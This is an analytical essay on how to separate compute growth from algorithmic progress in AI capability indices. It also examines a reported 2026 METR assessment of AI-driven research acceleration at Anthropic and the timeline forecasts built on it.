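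Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5x between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), or roughly 3.5x a year between their midpoints. But the gain had already reached 7.8x by the middle period, so the estimates show no improvement in shared efficiency after that. The standard errors are large enough that some later progress may have gone undetected, but the results don't show the steady improvement that an average of 3.5x a year suggests.

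### Whether yearly gains multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate innovations overlap. Multiplying the individually measured savings predicts a total of 21.7x, but the combined saving was 7.9x. When they reverted four Transformer components together, efficiency fell by 1.33x rather than the expected 3.55x. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did alongside the components of its own time, so testing components one by one exaggerates each one's importance. The subtraction avoids this error because it measures the combined effect of a whole recipe.

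Vladimir Nesov argues that most algorithmic gains help only the models of their time. Better filtering of training data, for example, may stop helping once models grow large enough to need the text that the filter removed. He compares these gains to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, but does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Gains from cheaper chips, however, do accumulate.

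As evidence, he cites a comparison in the paper that introduced Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer. When trained on the same data, an improved Transformer was about 5x as efficient as the original from six years earlier, a gain of about 1.3x a year.

However, the best-known gains, including the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have carried over to larger models. Comparing models far apart in time also avoids chaining yearly rates together. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the first GPT-4 and scores higher, with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. That is a saving of at least 2.8x a year, though distillation may have helped. This shows that gains can last for nearly two years, but it is weaker support for compounding a 6x gain over a decade.

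Anson Ho raises a similar concern in Epoch AI's newsletter. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, it should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms could explain so large a gain, and suggests that better data and scale dependence explain the rest.

Capability indices have a similar problem, because they add a gain in software engineering to an earlier gain in general knowledge as if both were the same ability. This hardly matters when comparing adjacent years, but over many years the total becomes difficult to interpret as a compute saving on any particular task.

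### Dividing the interaction

If better recipes make the line steeper, some of the gain appears only when the recipe and the compute change together. Let the old recipe have slope $k_0$, and let the new one have slope $k_1$ and score $g$ units higher at the old amount of compute. The rise in the index is

$$\Delta C = k_0\,\Delta\ln F + g + (k_1-k_0)\,\Delta\ln F$$

The last term is the interaction. Suppose the slope rises from 0.15 to 0.20, $g$ is 0.20 units, and compute grows tenfold, or 2.3 e-folds. Compute alone adds 0.35 units, the recipe alone adds 0.20, and the interaction adds 0.12. The total is 0.66 because the terms were rounded after adding.

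Subtracting compute's contribution from the total gain does not determine how to divide the interaction between compute and algorithms. The residual is 8.2x with the old slope and 2.7x with the new slope. Both are correct, because the new recipe needs 2.7x less compute than the old recipe to match the old model and 8.2x less to match the new one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a similar dependence on the target in image classification. The compute required for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute required for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

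Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. They average each contributor's added value over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With two contributors, each gets what it would have achieved alone plus half of the interaction. In the example, the recipe's share is 30% if it changes first and 48% if it changes after the compute, so its Shapley value is 39%. The averaging treats both inputs equally, but it doesn't show how much progress would remain if one of them stopped changing.

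Ho and colleagues used Shapley values in their 2024 paper because their fitted equation was nonlinear and gave no simple ratio between the inputs. Other methods produce quite different shares for compute and algorithms.

| Source | What it divides | Share for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Improvement in text prediction between pairs of models, by Shapley values | 5% to 40% |
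| Same paper's 3x a year, set against compute growth of 5x | Growth in effective compute | 41% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Improvement in image classification between pairs of models, by Shapley values | 25% to 70% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Yearly rise in the capability index | 54% |

In the 2024 paper, the share of progress attributed to algorithms fell to roughly 5% to 15% after the Transformer. Ho and colleagues suggest that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved, though Anson Ho does not consider the fall robust. The index-based estimate is higher partly because the index's scores include gains from post-training, which are not captured by a measure of text prediction.

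Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values, but to explain why models' scores differ. Training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, shared progress and developer differences account for about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to each model. Counting that remainder as algorithmic would raise the algorithmic share from about 21% to about 68%.

Their result for leading models relies heavily on a guess about how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5, and they attribute 2.9 to compute, more than the whole gain. This assumes that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it used ten times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵, compute would account for about 1.9 at the same slope, or 76% of the gain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, and compute remained the largest contributor to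 frontier progress.

### If training compute stopped growing

The index has been rising by 0.55 units a year. The accounts above differ on what would happen to it if the training compute of leading models stopped growing. The table converts each account's efficiency gain into units at a slope of 0.168, then into ECI points at 24 to 29 points per unit.

| Account | Efficiency gain per year | Rise in capability units | Rise in ECI points |
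|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6x | 0.30 | 7 to 9 |
| Experiments drive discovery, and experiment compute keeps growing (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5x | 0.21 | 5 to 6 |
| Experiments drive discovery, and all compute freezes | 2.2x in year one, 1.3x in year three | 0.14, then 0.05 | 3 to 4, then about 1 |
| Pre-training changes only, between major new architectures (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5x | 0.06 | About 2 |

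If the lines are parallel, the index's annual growth falls by a little under half, to 0.3 units, and stays there as long as researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, capping training runs alone removes only their direct contribution to growth. If experiment compute freezes too, discoveries continue for a while but become harder to make, and growth fades towards zero. The figures in the third row assume that doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of discovery, and that $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use. Different assumptions would change how quickly growth fades.

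The last row spreads the 2.6x and 3.7x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to changes other than the Transformer over the six years from 2017 to 2023. It omits better data and post-training, so it is probably too low for the index. A freeze would stop existing innovations from becoming more valuable with scale, but a new architecture could still bring a large jump at today's compute. Researchers might have trouble recognising such an architecture in small tests if its benefits appear only in larger runs.

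Nesov's objection works partly in the opposite direction here, because models would outgrow fewer gains if compute were frozen. Gains that expire because developers turn to new kinds of task would still be lost.

Training compute probably grew less than threefold in the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, which is close to a freeze. At the Llama slope, that growth explains at most 0.19 of the 0.91 units between the two models' scores, so recipes added at least 0.35 units a year. This fits the account with parallel lines better than the accounts that predict slower progress, although reasoning models may have been a one-time gain. The period does not test a freeze in all compute, because OpenAI's total compute kept growing, and most of it went to experiments in 2024.

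## What it means when the index speeds up

When the index starts to rise faster, an analyst who assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate attributes all of the additional growth to the residual. A modest acceleration in scores then becomes a large acceleration in estimated algorithmic progress. This affects how to interpret both the faster rise of the whole index since 2024 and a further speed-up that outside evaluators found at Anthropic in 2026.

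### The leverage in the subtraction

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, 1.85 times as fast. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, effective compute grew 8.4x a year before the break and 52x a year after it. Dividing by compute growth of 5x a year leaves a residual of 1.7x a year before the break and about 10x a year after it.

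Let $g$ be the yearly growth in effective compute before the break, in OOMs, $c$ the growth in training compute, and $s$ the factor by which the index speeds up. If $c$ stays the same, the residual's growth rate is multiplied by

$$\frac{sg-c}{g-c}=1+(s-1)\,\frac{g}{g-c}$$

Here $g$ is 0.93 and $c$ is 0.70, so the last fraction is about 4. Each 10% acceleration in the index therefore speeds up the residual by about 40%, and the 85% acceleration makes it grow about 4.5 times as fast. The fraction is large because compute growth explained about three quarters of the rise before 2024. If it had explained half, the fraction would be 2.

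The table repeats the calculation for the three conversion rates between compute and ECI points used so far.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Residual before April 2024 | Residual after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.7x | 10x | 6.2x |
| 11 | 1.1x | 5.1x | 4.4x |
| 15 | 0.7x | 2.1x | 3.0x |

The last column would be the same for any growth rate in training compute, not just 5x a year, as long as the rate was the same in both periods. To keep the residual at 1.7x, developers would have had to raise compute growth from 5x to about 31x a year.

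Compute growth for the leading models probably slowed instead. Epoch AI's data for this analysis include compute estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (range 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶), which is growth of about 1.6x a year. Dividing 52x by 1.6x would give a residual of about 32x a year after the break, more than almost any published estimate. A residual this high is a reason to doubt that the Llama slope applies to these models.

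### How firm the 2024 break is

Epoch AI's fit uses 17 record-setting models out of 149. The 90% interval for the index's rise is 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. At 9 points per tenfold increase and compute growth of 5x a year, the residual is 0.9x to 3.3x before the break and 5.6x to 20x after it. The break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

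Two lines always fit better than one, so Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise a fit for extra parameters. The more lenient one favoured two lines by a ratio of 13.5 to 1, and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on the lenient measure and 80% on the stricter one. This is reasonable evidence that the best scores did not follow a single straight line.

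The acceleration is weaker evidence that progress before 2024 was slow. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 104 or 109 in December 2021, depending on whether you start with Google's Gopher or its GLaM, to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is 13 to 17 points a year, about as fast as the rise after the break. The record then rose by less than 2 points in 13 months, until GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 in April 2024. The trend line before the break averages this fast period and the flat one, so the acceleration could be a return to the earlier pace after a pause. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this, since Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, but the flat period would then make up an even larger part of the baseline.

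Epoch AI also required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit cannot show a sudden jump and turns any jump into a steeper slope. Epoch AI later compared eight kinds of curve, and the one that allowed a jump at the arrival of reasoning models predicted new scores best. The 4.7-point jump of September 2024, spread over the 20 months between the break and the end of the data, would add about 2.8 points a year to the later slope. Without it, the slope after the break would be about 12.7 points a year and the residual about 5x instead of 10x. Half of the apparent yearly rate of algorithmic progress could therefore come from a single event that cannot be expected to recur each year.

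The acceleration also depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A fourth index, which Epoch AI built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, followed one straight line throughout. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

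A speed-up in the index may also be temporary. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that METR's time horizons are growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. On that view, some of the residual since 2024 is uncounted growth in reinforcement-learning compute.

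### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access to some of its private data on compute and research. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Cunningham and Whitfill also worked on the models of research feedback and experiment compute described earlier.

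METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, which thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in several areas, and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

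METR's main public evidence is a chart of scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, read from it that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since then. METR gives the ratio as 1.9x, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Drawing also on the private evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and members of its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

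METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic gave in the technical document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says this is because its estimate includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists these unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

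The 1.9x ratio compares one rise in the index with another, so it doesn't depend on a slope. Converting the two rates into effective compute does, and the subtraction then gives implausible results for a change this large. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on Epoch AI's, and training compute grew by 5x a year throughout, the residual rises from 9x to about 330x a year at 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and from 2x to 17x at 15 points. A residual of 330x would mean that Anthropic could match its October 2025 models a year later with less than a third of a percent of the compute. Apart from a few comparisons over short periods, which Scher and his critic both distrusted, no direct measurements of catch-up progress support a rate that high for a whole year and a whole range of skills. The slope from the Llama models must be wrong for these models, and perhaps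 the assumption of equal points is too.

METR's ratio falls to 1.4x when the trend includes models from other developers. Globaia gives two interpretations that METR considered. Anthropic may have been behind the best models in 2025, in which case part of its later gain was catching up and 1.4x is a better estimate for the field. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would inflate the earlier scores and make 1.4x too low.

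An aggregate can also speed up without any company accelerating, if a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd (2026) describes this for revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so the combined growth rate moved towards 10x as Anthropic's share grew. The best score on an index can speed up in the same way if a company whose scores are rising faster overtakes the leader.

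### Why METR ruled out compute and credited AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Public data make this plausible. The index rose by 14 more points a year than before, and for compute alone to explain that increase, compute growth would have had to rise from 5x a year to between 43x and 180x a year. But METR relied on Anthropic's internal compute data, which the public cannot see.

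A company could also have sped up by hiring more people, collecting a lot of new data or making one important discovery. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that such events might have started the acceleration but that they could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, with considerable uncertainty, is that Anthropic's use of its own AI models for research causes about 80% of the current speed-up. The rest could come from any of the other causes.

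Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does are consistent with AI contributing more over time, but not with a large early contribution. In Anthropic's monthly ratings of 378 kinds of research task, which Globaia reproduces, AI mostly assisted in August 2025. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August 2026. The slope changed in October 2025, before Claude led any significant share of the work. This agrees with METR's view that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It also means that the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

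Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast as they would without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up each person's work does not speed up a company by the same factor if work still has to wait for training runs or decisions.

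The gain still depends on compute even if it is credited to AI. Anthropic runs its research agents on chips, and METR collected data on how much Anthropic spent on them. That compute is not training compute, so its effect goes into the residual, as the effect of experiments does. If Anthropic had to give the agents less compute, the residual they produce could shrink even if training compute stayed the same.

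Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR kept the right to state its conclusions and to say whether they depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore check the rise in the index but have to trust METR on its cause. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening, includes METR's remark that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

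Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

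METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, because causes other than AI matter more than METR thinks, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A slow baseline would have the same effect as the flat year after GPT-4 has in Epoch AI's fit. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

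Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends overstate progress in real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from ECI scores had predicted. His data include almost nothing from Anthropic, so they don't directly contradict METR's finding, but they do suggest that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks can double without the rate of useful progress doubling.

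### One large run or a steeper slope

A single large training run could also produce a year of fast progress. Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman raised this possibility on the website Scheme on 10 November. According to Globaia, they say a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a process in which each improvement speeds up the next does. If the jump came from one bigger run, they estimate the real speed-up at 1.2x to 1.5x. The obvious candidate for the run is Claude Mythos. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

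Suppose Anthropic's index was at zero in October 2025 and at 29 a year later. The table compares a lasting slope of 29 points a year with the old slope of 15 points a year plus a single 14-point jump in the sixth month.

| Months after October 2025 | Lasting slope | One jump in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 22 |
| 9 | 22 | 25 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 |
| 24 | 58 | 44 |

Both cases give 29 points after a year, so the total gain cannot distinguish them. With a lasting slope, models released after the large run keep improving at the new pace, whereas after a jump, improvement returns to the old pace. Between months 9 and 12, the index gains 7 points with a lasting slope and 4 with a jump.

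Models 2, 3 and 4 come from roughly those months. thezvi considers them decisive because a step at Mythos no longer fits the data with them included. But the two cases differ by only 3 or 4 points there, about the same as the margin of error that Epoch AI gives for a single leading model. Developers can also keep improving a large new model for months through post-training, which would spread the gains from one large run over several releases and make them look like a slope. The new models make a single jump less likely but don't rule it out. More releases would help, since the two cases are 14 points apart after two years.

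The size of the training run also matters. Informal estimates put Mythos at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. At 9 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 13-fold step adds 10 to 17 points, enough to explain most of the additional 14. However, the old slope of 15 points already includes ordinary compute growth. If Anthropic had been increasing its compute by 5x a year, only the part of the step above that trend would count, which is worth 4 to 6 points. The single-run explanation is therefore strongest if compute had grown slowly across Anthropic's earlier models, and its upper estimate depends on a guess about Mythos's compute that could easily be off by a factor of three.

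METR's finding on compute is the best evidence against the single-run explanation, because METR saw figures that outsiders have to guess. But its published statement that "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" did not cause the speed-up does not fully rule that explanation out. Anthropic's total training compute could have grown steadily while the compute of its best model jumped, if the company put more of the total into one run. The public version does not show whether METR examined total compute or the compute of the best model. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the compute that matters is that of the models whose scores make up the line.

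### How the AI Futures Project used the figures

Within days, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about AI systems taking over AI research, used METR's estimates in new forecasts published on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that the pace has doubled and METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. It concludes that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the logarithm of 2 gives this figure ($2^{0.8}$ is 1.74), while taking 80% of the additional pace gives 1.8.

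The forecast separates out AI's share of the speed-up because that share can compound, as better models speed up research, which produces better models. A speed-up from a larger training run or a one-time discovery would not continue in this way. The index alone cannot provide this breakdown, so the forecast relies on METR's judgement for it.

A speed-up of 1.7x is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, according to Globaia, even the most optimistic of the six forecasters had put the chance of such a fast pace by then below 4%. All six now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match the best human experts at almost every cognitive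 task before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Changing METR's inputs within its own range moves AI's contribution a great deal. The table applies the same calculation to other values.

| Overall speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 80% | 1.2x |
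| 1.4x (with other developers' models) | 80% | 1.3x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.4x |
| 2x (METR's central figure) | 80% | 1.7x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 80% | 2.4x |

The low rows overlap with the 1.2x to 1.5x that the Scheme writers consider possible, which leads them to expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. Under the central figure, if progress continues at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain also speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years, with a small chance of far more. METR's data cover about one year since the slope changed, which is too short to distinguish a steady faster pace from one that keeps rising.

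thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can make dramatic differences to when it reaches a milestone. This is the leverage of the subtraction again, since both calculations turn small differences in a growth rate into large differences in the result.

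### The frontier in November 2026

The best ECI score has since risen again. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra in September. Globaia does not report the model's training compute, so the gain cannot be divided between compute and recipe.

Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, which scored about 162 in June, is a better comparison for the model than Astra. Comparing the model with Astra would repeat the mistake of comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4, because the two companies have different recipes. The model scored 12 points higher than Fable 5 five months later, a gain of 29 points a year, which is the same rate METR found on Anthropic's index.

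The match may be partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI seems to have refitted the index since June. GPT-4 scored 126 in the Epoch AI table that put Fable 5 at 162, but it scores 122 on Globaia's chart, which widens the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 24 points to 28. Scores at the top of the scale may also have moved. Fable 5 might score higher than 162 on the new fit, which would make the gain smaller.

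If the gain is 12 points, it corresponds to between 6x and 22x more effective compute, depending on the slope. The residual over the five months could then be as high as 22x, if Anthropic used no more compute than for Fable 5 and the shallower slope is right, or below 1x, if it used ten times as much and the steeper slope is right. If Anthropic disclosed that the run was at most twice the size of Fable 5's, the residual would be at least 3x on either slope.
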